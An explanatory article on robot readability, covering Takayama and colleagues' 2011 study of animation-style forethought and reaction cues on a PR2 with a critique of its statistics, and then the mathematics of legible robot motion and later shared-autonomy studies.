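# Leila Takayama on robot readability: using animation principles to show what a robot intends

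## Why a planning robot looks idle, and how animation can show it thinking

Robot readability is how well people can tell what a robot is doing and what it will do next. It is a topic in human-robot interaction, a field that draws on engineering, psychology and design to study what happens when people and robots share a space. Someone who can read a robot knows when to step out of its way and when it is waiting for help.

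In *Expressing Thought*, Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) tested whether techniques from character animation could make a robot easier to read. They gave the robot forethought, expressive movement just before an action that makes it seem to think first, and reaction, expressive movement afterward that shows happiness at success or disappointment at failure. Viewers watched animated clips, not a physical robot. Forethought made viewers more confident in their interpretations of the robot, but not significantly more accurate.

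Leila Takayama is a social scientist who studied psychology and cognitive science at Berkeley and took a PhD in communication at Stanford in 2008. In 2011 she and her co-author Wendy Ju worked at Willow Garage, a robotics company in Menlo Park, California. Doug Dooley, a professional character animator at Pixar, made the clips. Takayama later went to GoogleX and then became a professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz. TUM, the technical university in Munich where she has been a fellow, and DHL's slide deck *Collaborative productivity is within reach* (2025) both list her as vice president of design and human-robot interaction at Robust.AI, which makes warehouse robots.

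The robot in the clips is the PR2, a research robot that Willow Garage built. The company's *PR2 User Manual* (2012) gives its weight as about 450 pounds. It rolls on four powered casters and has two seven-jointed arms, a torso that slides up and down on a rail, and a head that turns and tilts, with cameras where a person would have a face. According to IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine (2014), Willow Garage lent eleven PR2s to research institutions on free two-year leases and began selling the robot in autumn 2010 at a list price of $400,000. The people who worked around a PR2 every day were therefore mostly roboticists, who ought to have been better than anyone at guessing what it was doing.

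### The idle-robot problem

Before a robot like the PR2 moves an arm, its software has to find a trajectory, which is a series of joint positions that brings the gripper to its target without hitting the furniture or the robot's own body. This takes time, and the robot doesn't need to move while it plans, so it looks the same as a robot with nothing to do. When the plan is ready, it suddenly starts moving. Takayama and colleagues report that even robotics researchers sometimes mistook a planning robot for an idle one, and that darting arms or moving treads had narrowly missed them.

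Takayama opens her TED talk, *What's it like to be a robot?*, with an example from her first visit to Willow Garage in 2008. A robot rolled into the hallway, came up to her and stopped. It "stared blankly past me", did nothing for a while, spun its head around 180 degrees and drove off. Her host explained that the robot had been trying to get from one point to another and she was in its way, so it had to work out a different route. Its computers were probably busiest while it seemed to be doing nothing.

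The robot in that hallway failed in two ways. Its software treated a person like a chair, which is the failure Takayama dwells on in the talk. She would gladly have moved, and a robot that could count on that would have finished its errand sooner. The robot also gave no sign that it was working on anything. Better perception alone would not fix this, because a robot that recognises people will still sometimes have to stop and plan, and it will look just as idle while it does. Faster computers would shorten the pause, but the robot would still start moving just as abruptly.

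Surprising people can be dangerous as well as rude. A planner can steer around people where they are standing, but they don't stay there when startled. Thirteen years after the animation study, Takayama argued in the World Economic Forum's *Should robotic design follow these three laws?* (2024) that a robot should not pass people too closely or too quickly, however good its collision avoidance is, because startled people move "erratically and unsafely". The PR2's hardware makes a surprise less dangerous. Springs carry the weight of its arms, so the motors can be small, and an arm that meets a person gives way instead of pushing through. Willow Garage still told owners to make sure visitors knew that the robot "could move unexpectedly". The software limited the shoulder joints to 2.1 radians (about 120 degrees) per second, which is quick for anyone within reach.

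People also stop tolerating robots that get in their way. UC Santa Cruz's *Love ’em or hate ’em, robots are here to stay*, a profile of Takayama, describes hospital robots that deliver towels and charts perfectly well but don't make room for nurses hurrying down a hallway, so the nurses shut them down.

### What animators know about showing thought

When people are thinking, they show it through small changes in expression and posture. The PR2 has no face, and it can change its posture in only a few ways that an onlooker would notice. Animators work under similar constraints when they bring inanimate objects to life, so Takayama and Ju worked with one.

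Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston set out the Disney studio's working principles in *The Illusion of Life* (1981). Anticipation prepares the audience for an action, as when a character winds up before a throw. Follow-through helps the action reach a realistic conclusion, so that the character does not freeze once the ball has gone. Forethought is anticipation applied to a robot. Reaction, like follow-through, comes after the action, but it also has to show the audience how the character feels about the result.

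In an influential 1987 paper, John Lasseter of Pixar applied the Disney principles to 3-D computer animation, and his argument about thought matters most here. He wrote that if a character performs a series of unrelated actions, the audience will see that an animator is moving it. Its actions have to look like the results of its own thinking. One way to achieve this is to move the eyes or head first and the body afterward, so that the character appears to have thought the action through before doing it.

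Lasseter's example, which Takayama and colleagues quote at length, is a character who wants to snatch some cheese from a mousetrap. His eyes should lead his hand by a good margin "because this is a big decision". He needs time to see that the job looks tricky and to wonder whether the cheese is worth it before he grabs it. A glance is enough before a trivial action but a risky one needs a long look, so viewers can infer from the length of the look how big the decision is. When something surprises the character, the body should move before the eyes.

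By that standard, the PR2's ordinary behaviour is misleading. Its arm shoots out while its head points somewhere else, a pattern animators reserve for a character taken by surprise, even though the robot has carefully calculated the movement.

Roboticists had borrowed from animators before 2011, but much of that work aimed to give robots character. Designers used animation techniques to make robots such as iCat engaging and expressive, or to exaggerate a robot's behaviour in ways that might help teach social skills to children with autism. Takayama and colleagues had a narrower aim, which was mainly to show people what a robot intends to do. Even when a robot has plenty of personality, people may not be able to tell which way it is about to turn.

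### Building the cues

Dooley animated a computer model of the PR2 performing four tasks: opening a door, delivering a drink, ushering a person into a room, and asking a person for help to plug into a power outlet. The team chose tasks that a real PR2 could do, and varied whether the robot acts for a person or for itself and whether the task is mainly physical or mainly communicative. Each of these categories includes two of the four tasks.

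Each performance contains functional motion, the movement a task physically requires, such as grasping a door handle. Some also contain expressive motion, which is meant to tell an observer something. The clips without forethought or reaction contain only functional motion, and the team modelled them as closely as possible on how the PR2 behaved at the time. This was a sensible baseline because the practical question was what expressive motion would add to the robot Willow Garage already had.

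To show engagement, an animator might tip the whole body forward or back from near the floor, but the PR2 has no joint there. Dooley instead had it roll a very small distance forward or back, so that it seemed engaged with the person or object in front of it. The torso rose slightly to show confidence and positive thoughts, and dropped slightly to show doubt and negative ones. People read a straight or sagging back in much the same way.

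Takayama and colleagues call the timing crucial. The expressive movement comes an instant before the functional one, and the robot looks in the direction it is about to turn before it turns. The PR2 already paused before acting, and that pause was the problem. The animation gives people something to see in the moment before the action, though it makes the whole performance a little longer.

After the action, the robot uses the same few joints to show its reaction. It lifts its torso and rolls away at a lively pace if it succeeded, or sinks and slumps off slowly if it failed. Dooley started from the idea that the robot should seem to want to succeed at each task, so the emotion it shows is always about the goal rather than a general cheerfulness.

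The door scene includes a robot and a person. Without forethought, the robot makes only the movement needed to grab the door knob. With forethought, it first looks around the door handle and scratches its head. From the look, a viewer can tell that the next action will involve the handle. The head-scratch is a human habit with no mechanical use to a PR2, and it conveys only that the robot is puzzling over something. A viewer who saw the scratch alone would learn that an action might be coming, but not which one. A cue could therefore conceivably make a robot seem thoughtful without making its next move any easier to guess.

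A separate clip shows the robot succeeding or failing at the task. Without a reaction, the robot makes only its functional movements. With a reaction, it also raises or lowers its torso and varies its exit speed depending on the outcome, so a viewer who looked away at the critical moment could still work out whether the door had opened.

Takayama and colleagues suggest that the software managing a working robot's task list could trigger these behaviours. Because it tracks which task comes next and whether each one succeeds or fails, it can trigger the matching forethought just before a task and a reaction once the outcome is registered. This is simple, but it makes the display less closely linked to any real computation. Lasseter's character hesitates for as long as the decision takes, whereas a robot built this way would hesitate on cue. Its hesitation would accurately signal that an action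 was imminent but reveal little about how hard the planning had been. The timing would also matter. If the robot scratched its head while the planner was still running, the gesture would fill the motionless pause that misleads people. If it waited until the plan was ready, the gesture would make the action seem less sudden, but the robot would still look idle up to then.

### Where function and expression overlap

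The division into functional and expressive motion is a simplification, and Takayama and colleagues do not claim that the two are fully separate. When a robot needs a person to plug it in, asking for help is the task, so little of the task remains without the expressive movement. This is one reason they included two communicative tasks among the four.

In physical tasks, too, the same movement can be both functional and expressive. The PR2's main cameras are in its head, so a real PR2 may have to turn its head toward a door handle to locate it, and the glance that counts as expression in the clip would then be part of the task. Shimon, a marimba-playing robot that Takayama and colleagues cite, is a clearer example. It has to lift its mallet and move visibly toward the next note in order to play, and the human musicians use that movement to keep time with it. Roboticists later took this further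 and asked how the path of a reaching arm could reveal its goal, a property they call legibility.

The clips also make the robot look somewhat more capable than it is, because the animated PR2 did not obey all the physical limits of the real one. Takayama and colleagues single out the speed of the torso lift, which is much slower on the real robot. Willow Garage lists a maximum of 0.013 metres per second over a travel of 310 millimetres, so a real PR2 needs about 24 seconds to rise from its lowest position to its highest, and about a second and a half to rise just two centimetres. The speed is limited because the nut on the screw that drives the lift heats up, and exceeding the limit does permanent damage. The head is much less of a problem, since it can turn at up to 6 radians per second, fast enough for a quarter turn in under a third of a second.

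So the looking cue would transfer to the real machine fairly easily, but the torso cue, used to distinguish happiness from disappointment, might look sluggish in both directions. Willow Garage could already drive a physical PR2 from animations made in Maya, a commercial animation program, but the setup had no collision avoidance yet, and Takayama and colleagues considered it somewhat risky for study participants.

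## The 2011 experiment: viewers became surer, but no more accurate

Takayama and colleagues expected forethought to make the robot more readable, so that viewers would interpret its actions better and feel surer of their interpretations. They also expected viewers to rate a robot with forethought more favourably. They expected reaction to improve only the ratings, whether the robot succeeded or failed at its task.

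### What the respondents saw and answered

The team recruited 273 adult volunteers through local mailing lists and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person saw one of four versions of the animated PR2, with forethought, reaction, both, or neither, so the team measured the effect of each cue by comparing different groups of people. Everyone saw the robot succeed at two tasks and fail at two, in random order.

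Each respondent first watched four clips, one for each task, that stopped before the robot had carried out the action. Four more clips then showed how each task turned out.

After each clip, respondents described what was happening and what the robot seemed to be trying to do, and rated how confident they were in their reading of its intention (their sureness) from 1 to 7. They also rated how appealing, approachable, competent, confident, intelligent, safe and superior the robot was, again from 1 to 7. The robot's rated confidence is a separate measure from the viewer's sureness, and the results for the two differ.

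Respondents also wrote what they would do next if they were the person in the clip. These answers are the most directly relevant to the problem of people standing in the way of a robot that is about to move, but Takayama and colleagues report no results from them.

To measure accuracy, the team chose two verbs for each task: "open" and "enter" for the door, "serve" and "deliver" for the drink, "direct" and "greet" for ushering, and "plug" and "charge" for the power outlet. A respondent's description of the robot's intention scored 1 if it contained at least one of the task's verbs and 0 if it didn't. The team took this method, called the keyword match, from software that sorts survey answers automatically. It leaves little to a coder's judgement, but the scores depend heavily on the choice of verbs.

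### What forethought changed

The results below come from the four clips that stopped before the action. F measures the difference between the groups relative to the variation within them, and a value near 1 is about what chance alone would produce. The last column gives approximations based on the published F values.

| Measure | Without forethought | With forethought | F | p | Approximate effect size (d) |
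|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword match | not reported | not reported | 0.82 | .37 | 0.06 |
| Sureness | 5.20 | 5.69 | 26.43 | < .0001 | 0.31 |
| Appeal | 4.27 | 4.83 | 34.18 | < .001 | 0.36 |
| Approachability | 4.54 | 5.05 | 27.05 | < .001 | 0.32 |

Viewers who saw forethought were about half a point surer of their descriptions, but those descriptions were not significantly more likely to contain one of the expected verbs. They also rated the robot about half a point more appealing and more approachable. Forethought had no significant effect on ratings for the other five adjectives. Because one of seven adjectives might well have shown an effect by chance, Takayama and colleagues required a p-value below .0071 (.05 divided by 7) for each. The p-values for appeal and approachability were both well below that threshold.

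The effect size d expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, approximates d as 2t/√N, where t is the square root of F when there are only two groups. With the error degrees of freedom (df) in place of N, this becomes 2√(F/df), which for sureness is 2√(26.43/1067), or about 0.31. By the usual benchmarks, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, though Lakens warns against applying them rigidly. An effect of 0.31 means that a sureness rating drawn at random from the forethought group would be higher than one from the other group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if forethought made no difference.

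Viewers who were surer of their descriptions also tended to find the robot more appealing (a correlation of .42) and more approachable (.31). Some of the added confidence may come from general goodwill toward a livelier robot, but it is equally possible that people like a robot more when they think they understand it.

Greater confidence without greater accuracy may not help someone who works next to a robot. A person who is confident but wrong about what a PR2 will do may walk into the path of its arm, whereas someone who is unsure can keep back. Takayama and colleagues do not report whether the most confident viewers were also the ones whose descriptions matched, so the paper does not show how many viewers were confident but wrong. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026), by contrast, body motion made viewers' predictions more accurate but slightly lowered their confidence.

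### Why the match rate may not have moved

The keyword match differed far more between tasks than between the groups with and without forethought. It was 0.84 for the door, 0.78 for the power outlet, 0.64 for the drink and only 0.29 for ushering. Takayama and colleagues suggest that their clear staging gave the task away. The door clip contains a robot, a person and a door, and no other clip has a door, so a viewer could guess that the task involved the door without watching the robot closely. They propose repeating the test with real robots in the same realistic setting for every task.

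This explanation fits the door task well, since 84% of descriptions already matched and forethought had little room to help. It fits ushering poorly, because most viewers should have named that task if the staging had made it obvious, yet seven in ten descriptions contained neither verb.

The verb lists are a more likely explanation there. A respondent who wrote that the robot was trying to "usher" the person in, the paper's own term for the task, would have scored 0. So would one who wrote "invite", "guide" or "show her to the room". The drink list also omits "give", "bring" and "hand", all ordinary words for what the robot does. Conversely, a respondent could score 1 by writing "greet", even if they thought the robot was only saying hello and missed that it was trying to usher the person in.

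Errors of this kind make a real difference between the groups harder to detect. They could also bias the results against forethought in particular. A viewer who watches the robot look around the door handle and scratch its head might write that it is "examining the handle", which accurately describes the clip but scores 0. Whether this happened often enough to matter is unknown. Human judges could have settled the question by reading the descriptions without knowing which clip each respondent had seen.

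Takayama and colleagues do not report match rates for each task with and without forethought, so it is also possible that the cue helped viewers with one task and confused them about another, and the two effects cancelled out in the overall test.

The null result is also less precise than a sample of 273 suggests, so it does not rule out a gain in accuracy. Assuming equal groups and independent answers, the F value implies that the match rates with and without forethought differed by roughly two percentage points, with a margin of error of about five points either way. The paper does not state which group was ahead. If it was the forethought group, a true gain of seven points would still be compatible with the data.

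### Counting people or counting ratings

The error degrees of freedom in these tests look too high. Degrees of freedom are, roughly, the number of independent pieces of information used to estimate scatter. If 273 people each responded to four clips, they gave 1,092 responses, and the forethought tests have almost that many degrees of freedom, between 1,067 and 1,083. But the responses are not independent, because someone who rates the robot generously in one clip will probably do so in the next, and forethought varied only from person to person.

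*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates the danger with ten rats in two groups, each tested on three days. A researcher who treats the thirty measurements as thirty rats gets 28 degrees of freedom and a p-value of .045. The correct number is 8 degrees of freedom, and the same test statistic then gives a p-value of .069, which is not significant. Measuring the same rats again improves knowledge of those rats but adds little about rats in general, so counting each measurement as a separate rat makes the result look too precise and usually produces too many false positives. Mixed-effects models can use every measurement without averaging, but they do not remove the constraint. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* (Brysbaert and Debeer, 2025) works through an example with 20 people in two groups, each tested twice,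 and the comparison between groups keeps 18 degrees of freedom. For the forethought comparison, the equivalent number would be about 270.

Takayama and colleagues say their error term accounted for the repeated measures of each respondent, but they don't describe the model in enough detail to explain why the degrees of freedom were so high.

Forethought's effects on appeal and approachability remain significant (p < .001) when tested at the level of people. Takayama presents these tests of the same experiment in the lecture slides *embodied interactions with robotic agents* (2017). The F value for appeal falls from 34.18 to 12.48, on 262 degrees of freedom, and the one for approachability from 27.05 to 16.51, on 265. According to the slides, forethought explains 3% of the variance in each rating, which corresponds to a d of about 0.35, close to the estimates above.

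Takayama gives no such test for sureness or keyword match, but the worst case for sureness can be calculated. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, a guide to studies that randomise whole groups of students, gives the formula DE = 1 + ρ(m − 1) for the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the sample a study needs. In this experiment, m is the number of ratings per person, which is four, and ρ is how alike one person's ratings are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If every respondent had given the same sureness rating four times, the design effect would be 4, and the 1,092 ratings would be equivalent to 273 independent ones. Dividing the F value of 26.43 by 4 leaves about 6.6, with a p-value of about .01. People's ratings are never that uniform, so the true result should be stronger. The finding on sureness therefore stays significant at the usual 5%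 level even if the original test made no allowance for repeated ratings.

The same correction would not strengthen the evidence for the accuracy hypothesis, because it would lower the F value below 0.82. It could also make the margin of error around the match rates up to twice as wide.

### What reaction changed

For the clips showing the outcome, respondents' ratings of competence and intelligence correlated so closely (.83) that Takayama and colleagues averaged them into one "smart" score. Robots that reacted scored 4.72 and those that did not scored 3.86. The gap between success and failure was almost the same, with scores of 4.74 and 3.86. Looking pleased or disappointed therefore raised the robot's apparent intelligence about as much as completing the task did, which bears on whether expressive robots seem more capable than they are.

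The F value for reaction, 18.40, is surprisingly low for a gap this wide. Forethought produced a smaller gap in appeal but a much larger F value, with similar standard errors. Takayama and colleagues do not comment on this. In the 2017 slides, where Takayama tests competence alone at the level of people, reaction has a stronger effect, with an F value of 28.12 on 267 degrees of freedom.

According to the paper, reacting benefits a robot "regardless of whether it completed the task successfully", but the published test supports only a benefit averaged over successes and failures. The team reports only these averages, not the separate ratings of failing robots with and without a reaction that would be needed to show that disappointment helps a robot that has failed. It is plausible that a robot can soften a failure by acknowledging it, but a large gain after successes and a small one after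 failures could have produced the same average.

In their discussion, Takayama and colleagues also make claims about confidence that go beyond their results. They say that reaction made the robot seem both smarter and more confident. In the results, the robot seemed more confident when it succeeded (4.68 against 3.96), and reaction had no significant effect on any rating except "smart". They also say that people are more likely to see a robot with forethought as "sure of its subsequent actions". In the results, forethought made viewers surer of their own descriptions but did not significantly change how confident the robot seemed.

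Respondents also answered the questions about intention after the outcome clips, but the paper gives no keyword or sureness results for those clips. Its evidence on reaction covers only impressions of the robot, so it doesn't show whether a reaction helps people tell what happened.

### Limits of the clips

Takayama and colleagues name video as a limitation, since people don't necessarily respond to a robot on a screen as they do to one in the room. They expected reactions to a live robot to follow the same pattern more strongly. In *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025) had ten people watch a robot arm move a board-game piece, both live and on video, while varying only the speed and pauses of the movement. When people watched live, a longer stop before the lift made the arm seem more intelligent, and a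 faster withdrawal made it seem more alive. On video, there were no significant differences in perceived intelligence, animacy or human-likeness, though the experiment may have been too small to detect them. The results give some reason to think that the 2011 ratings would hold up with a physical robot, but they give no reason to expect better accuracy, because the experiment did not test whether viewers could identify an intention correctly.

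The choice of tasks also limits the results. Ushering is the only communicative task that the robot performs for someone else, so its low match rate might reflect that kind of task, the particular clip or the two verbs. Brysbaert and Debeer explain that researchers who want to generalise beyond their stimuli have to treat the stimuli as a sample too, and four stimuli are a very small sample.

The forethought clips combined all of Dooley's cues. Takayama and colleagues did this deliberately, to see whether the approach worked at all before testing the cues separately, so nobody knows which cue made viewers surer, or whether a glance alone would have done as well. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) show how to separate such cues in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*. They asked viewers to compare videos of a robot arm whose motion differed in one feature, and found that changing a single feature could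 make a state such as hesitance or curiosity look more intense.

Respondents could also replay the clips. Takayama and colleagues concluded that it would have been better to show each clip once and record how quickly and how certainly people read it, which is how animators test readability. Someone who meets a PR2 in a corridor sees its action only once and may have about a second to act on what they see. If forethought helps people recognise an action sooner, an experiment that allows replays and doesn't time responses would miss that benefit.

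### Citing the study

Later papers have often described the findings more generously than the results justify. In *Animation Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies*, Schulz, Torresen and Herstad (2018) reviewed 27 articles with at least 1,180 participants, almost a quarter of whom came from this experiment. They write that the animations made it easier to understand which task the robot was doing, and they report the gains in appeal, intelligence and competence but leave out the keyword match. Bector and colleagues cite the study as evidence that anticipation and reaction can make a robot's actions "easier to interpret". That wording is defensible if "easier" means that viewers felt surer, but most readers will take it to mean that viewers were right more often. The 2011 paper's abstract encourages this reading by opening with the claim that the two techniques can help people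 figure out what a robot is doing and predict what it will do next.

The experiment is good evidence that forethought made viewers of an animated PR2 surer of their interpretations and made the robot more appealing and approachable, and that reaction made it seem smarter. It does not show that either cue helps people identify a robot's intention more accurately. The paper reports an accuracy result only for forethought, and it was not significant. That result is not good evidence that forethought has no effect on accuracy either, because the verb lists were crude and the margin of error was wide.

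## From readable animation to the mathematics of legible motion

Dooley animated every one of the PR2's cues by hand, so each new task would have needed an animator. A robot that chooses its own movements needs a rule for telling readable movements from unreadable ones, and several roboticists set out to write such a rule.

In *Anticipation in Robot Motion* (2011), Gielniak and Thomaz of Georgia Tech described gesture software for Simon, a robot with a humanoid upper body. They reasoned that most gestures contain one hand pose that carries the meaning, such as the raised palm in "stop". Their algorithm groups the frames of a recorded gesture by the direction the palm faces, treats the largest group as the meaningful pose, and rebuilds the gesture so that this pose comes sooner.

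Gielniak and Thomaz also timed their viewers, which Takayama and colleagues had concluded they should have done in their own study. Eighty-two people watched six gestures once each and stopped the video as soon as they could name what they saw. Among those who answered correctly, people stopped the video 697 milliseconds sooner on average when the gesture was anticipatory. Gielniak and Thomaz showed another 210 people videos that ended at set points. More of them named the gesture correctly with anticipation than without it when the video ended between 40% and 100% of the way to the telling pose. The difference was not significant at earlier or later cutoffs.

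A year later, in *Enhancing Interaction Through Exaggerated Motion Synthesis*, Gielniak and Thomaz (2012) presented software to exaggerate a robot's movements in real time. It finds the joints that contribute most to a movement, drives those harder and damps the rest. The robot, Simon, acted out a fable by Aesop, and 54 people then filled in six words missing from the text. They recalled each word better if an exaggerated movement had accompanied its line, by 11 to 41 percentage points. Eye tracking of 68 other people showed that they looked longer at the exaggerated parts of the body. The experiments tested memory and attention, but not whether people could tell what Simon was about to do.

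Reaching was the only one of 13 gestures for which the anticipation software did not choose the most recognisable pose. At most a quarter of viewers correctly labelled any still frame of it. A single pose cannot convey the meaning of a reach, because that meaning depends on which object the hand is moving towards.

### Reading a goal from a path

At Carnegie Mellon University, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Legible motion lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the correct goal, as when someone sees a woman pouring beans into a grinder and infers that she wants coffee. Predictable motion matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. Someone who already knows the woman wants coffee would expect her to pour beans into the grinder.

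In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, which combines the 2013 paper with a sequel, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) compare the two properties to handwriting. People make an effort to write legibly when someone else has to read the result, but use their usual scrawl in a diary. Someone who opened the diary would expect the scrawl but might not be able to read it.

Dragan and Srinivasa cite Takayama and colleagues for the word "readable" and present their own definition of legibility as an interpretation of that word for motion. They also list the 2011 study among the methods that apply animation principles directly to a robot's movement. Their own method starts from a model of the observer and uses no animation principles. The robot searches for the movement that would let that observer infer the right goal soonest.

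The model is based on a finding from psychology that people expect an agent to pursue its goal efficiently. A cost function C represents what they consider efficient. If they expect a hand to go straight to an object, C can be the length of the hand's path. The predictability score is exp(−C), so it falls exponentially as C increases.

Inferring the goal takes Bayes' rule, which requires the probability of the movement so far for each possible goal. Dragan and Srinivasa define this as the share of all routes from the start to that goal that begin with the observed movement, with cheap routes counting exponentially more than expensive ones. Adding up every possible route is impractical, so they let the cheapest one stand in for the rest. The result is

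P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

where S is the start, Q is the hand's current position, V_G(X) is the cost of the cheapest route from X to goal G, and P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The probabilities of all the candidate goals are scaled to add up to 1. The cost of the path so far is the same whatever the goal, so it cancels. What remains is V_G(S) − V_G(Q), the progress the hand has made toward each goal. If the goals seemed equally likely at the start, the most probable one is the one to which the hand has made the most progress.

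The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement, with more weight on the early moments:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A simple weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the motion, so the weight falls from T at the start to zero at the end. Every reach eventually reveals its goal, and this weighting favors motions that reveal it sooner.

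### A worked example

Suppose a hand starts at (0, 0) and could be reaching for A at (−1, 4) or B at (1, 4), which seem equally likely. It is reaching for B, and the cost is path length. Both goals are 4.12 from the start.

Halfway along the straight path, the hand is at (0.5, 2), which is 2.06 from B and 2.50 from A. The probability of B is therefore exp(−2.06) / (exp(−2.06) + exp(−2.50)), or about 0.61. An observer guessing the goal at this point would do only a little better than chance.

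If the hand instead swings out to the right, through (1.5, 2), B is still 2.06 away but A is now 3.20 away, and the probability of B rises to about 0.76. The path lengthens from 4.12 to 4.56. The table also includes a much wider swing, through (3, 2), and gives the legibility score for each path, assuming that the hand takes equal time over each half and moves at a constant speed within it.

| Path to B | Probability of B halfway | Legibility score | Length | Predictability, relative to the straight path |
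|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, through (0.5, 2) | 0.61 | 0.58 | 4.12 | 1 |
| Bent, through (1.5, 2) | 0.76 | 0.65 | 4.56 | 0.65 |
| Wide, through (3, 2) | 0.84 | 0.72 | 6.43 | 0.10 |

An animator would recognise the bent path as exaggeration, one of the Disney principles. The bend comes from trying to raise the probability of B early, without anyone programming exaggeration in. Its direction also depends on the other possible goals. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is straight, because a bend to either side would suggest one of the outer goals.

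The wide path shows the problem with maximising the legibility score. It is more than 50% longer than the straight path, and its halfway probability is only eight percentage points higher than the modest bend's, yet it scores highest of the three. A still wider swing would raise that probability further, toward a ceiling of about 0.88. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with their cost, which adds up squared speeds, the optimiser can keep moving the path outward indefinitely. They therefore limit the cost to β, and they call this limit a trust region. Once the path reaches the limit, the optimiser in effect subtracts a penalty for unpredictability from the legibility score. In the example, a limit of 5 would permit the bent path but not the wide one.

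### Testing the model on people

Dragan and colleagues recruited 432 people through Mechanical Turk to watch videos of a character reaching for one of two objects close together. The character was a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a person whose head the team had cropped out so that gaze could not reveal the target. Each character had one path that the model scored as more predictable and another that it scored as more legible.

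To measure legibility, the team asked people to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73 (p = .019), while random guessing would have averaged 2.5. The effect was small (d is about 0.31 by Lakens's approximation), similar to forethought's effect on sureness in 2011. Unlike sureness, this score depends on being right, but it also depends on speed, so quicker answers alone could raise the average.

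In the predictability test, people drew the path they expected, then watched the video and rated how well it matched. Overall, the paths meant to be predictable scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale than the legible ones. This held for the dot and the human but not for HERB, whose legible path matched expectations at least as well as its predictable one.

The team asked five more people, with no technical background, how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought HERB would have to reach in from the side because its hand was so big that it would otherwise knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, in two straight segments. A third thought it would push against the other object for support. The model was based on the assumption that people find a straight reach efficient, but these people did not share that assumption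 when the arm looked unfamiliar.

This is a serious problem for the formalism, because every probability it computes depends on C. A robot with the wrong C can optimise its path for expectations that real observers don't have. The robot might learn C from people's demonstrations, or people might get used to how the robot moves. Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether people get used to it and found that familiarisation made motion significantly more predictable, but its usefulness depended on how natural the motion was initially.

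### Too much exaggeration

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the trust region with the dot alone, in slow 28-second videos. They analysed answers from 297 people, each of whom saw one of seven paths, from the straight line to a very wide swing. Legibility rose with the size of the swing up to β = 40 and then levelled off. β accounted for about 20% of the variance in scores, compared with 2% for the difference between paths in the first study.

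They had expected the widest swings to reduce legibility, but it did not fall significantly. In the individual scores, most people who watched the widest swing either answered almost at once or waited until the end. Recording when people stopped the video could not show what they thought in between. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path, named the goal and rated their confidence, and confident wrong answers counted against the path. The moderate swing scored better than both the straight line and the widest swing. People who saw the widest swing were also much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

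*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports that motion outside the trust region confuses people and makes them less confident that they know the robot's intent. The formula cannot produce this result because its probabilities have to add up to 1 over the goals on its list, so evidence against A always counts as evidence for B. A person watching a hand move far past both objects can instead conclude that the robot is broken.

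### What a path cannot show

The formalism covers only part of what Takayama and colleagues meant by readability. While a robot stands still, Q equals S, so the probability of each goal stays at its initial value. The modelled observer cannot tell a planning PR2 from an idle one, which is the problem that showing forethought was meant to solve.

Some of Dooley's cues would fit into the mathematics. Dragan and Srinivasa allow C to include gaze, so a glance at the door handle could count as evidence that the robot is going to open the door. The head-scratch would not fit, because it shows that the robot is still deciding, which is not a goal that a hand can reach. Reaction would not fit either, because the path ends at the goal and the score does not measure whether the robot appears pleased to have reached it.

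A robot could combine the approaches by showing forethought during the pause and then moving its arm along a legible path. But the 2011 experiment found no significant gain in accuracy from forethought, so the case for combining them depends on the path.

### Legible motion for people who are also moving

Roboticists still use the 2013 definitions. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) measures its paths with the same legibility score, and *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) adopts both properties as measures of how intelligible a robot's behaviour is. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) extends the approach to motion that some observers can read and others cannot.

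The people in the 2013 experiments only watched. In 2015, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had people do a physical task with a robot and found that legible motion led to more fluent collaboration than predictable motion (*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*). In two studies from 2026, the person's own movement also affects what the robot does.

In shared control, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps them reach it. This is useful for people with motor impairments, but they can't see what the robot has guessed. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the robot's helping movements reveal its guess. Because the person may push the joystick at any moment, the robot can't plan a whole path in advance, so it scores one small movement at a time. It compares how likely the movement would be if the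 person wanted the guessed object with how likely it would be if they wanted the object most easily confused with it. It then balances that ratio against getting closer to the guessed object.

Twenty people tried this in a two-dimensional simulation with two targets close together. Halfway through each trial, the simulation paused and participants named the target they thought the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than guessing, compared with 96% with medium legibility and 99% with high legibility. Participants rated high legibility more intuitive than medium (8.35 against 6.70 out of 10), but they rated the collaboration about the same (6.95 against 7.00), and some found the robot too assertive.

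Fifteen people then used a real six-jointed arm to reach for one of two boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible assistance raised the intuitiveness rating from 5.08 to 8.25 and cut the effort people put into the joystick by 27%, but trials took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Stopping a real arm midway seemed unsafe, so the team did not ask these people what the robot had inferred, and the evidence on accuracy comes from the simulation. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, but they warn that a clear, forceful movement toward the wrong box could be harder for the person to ignore.

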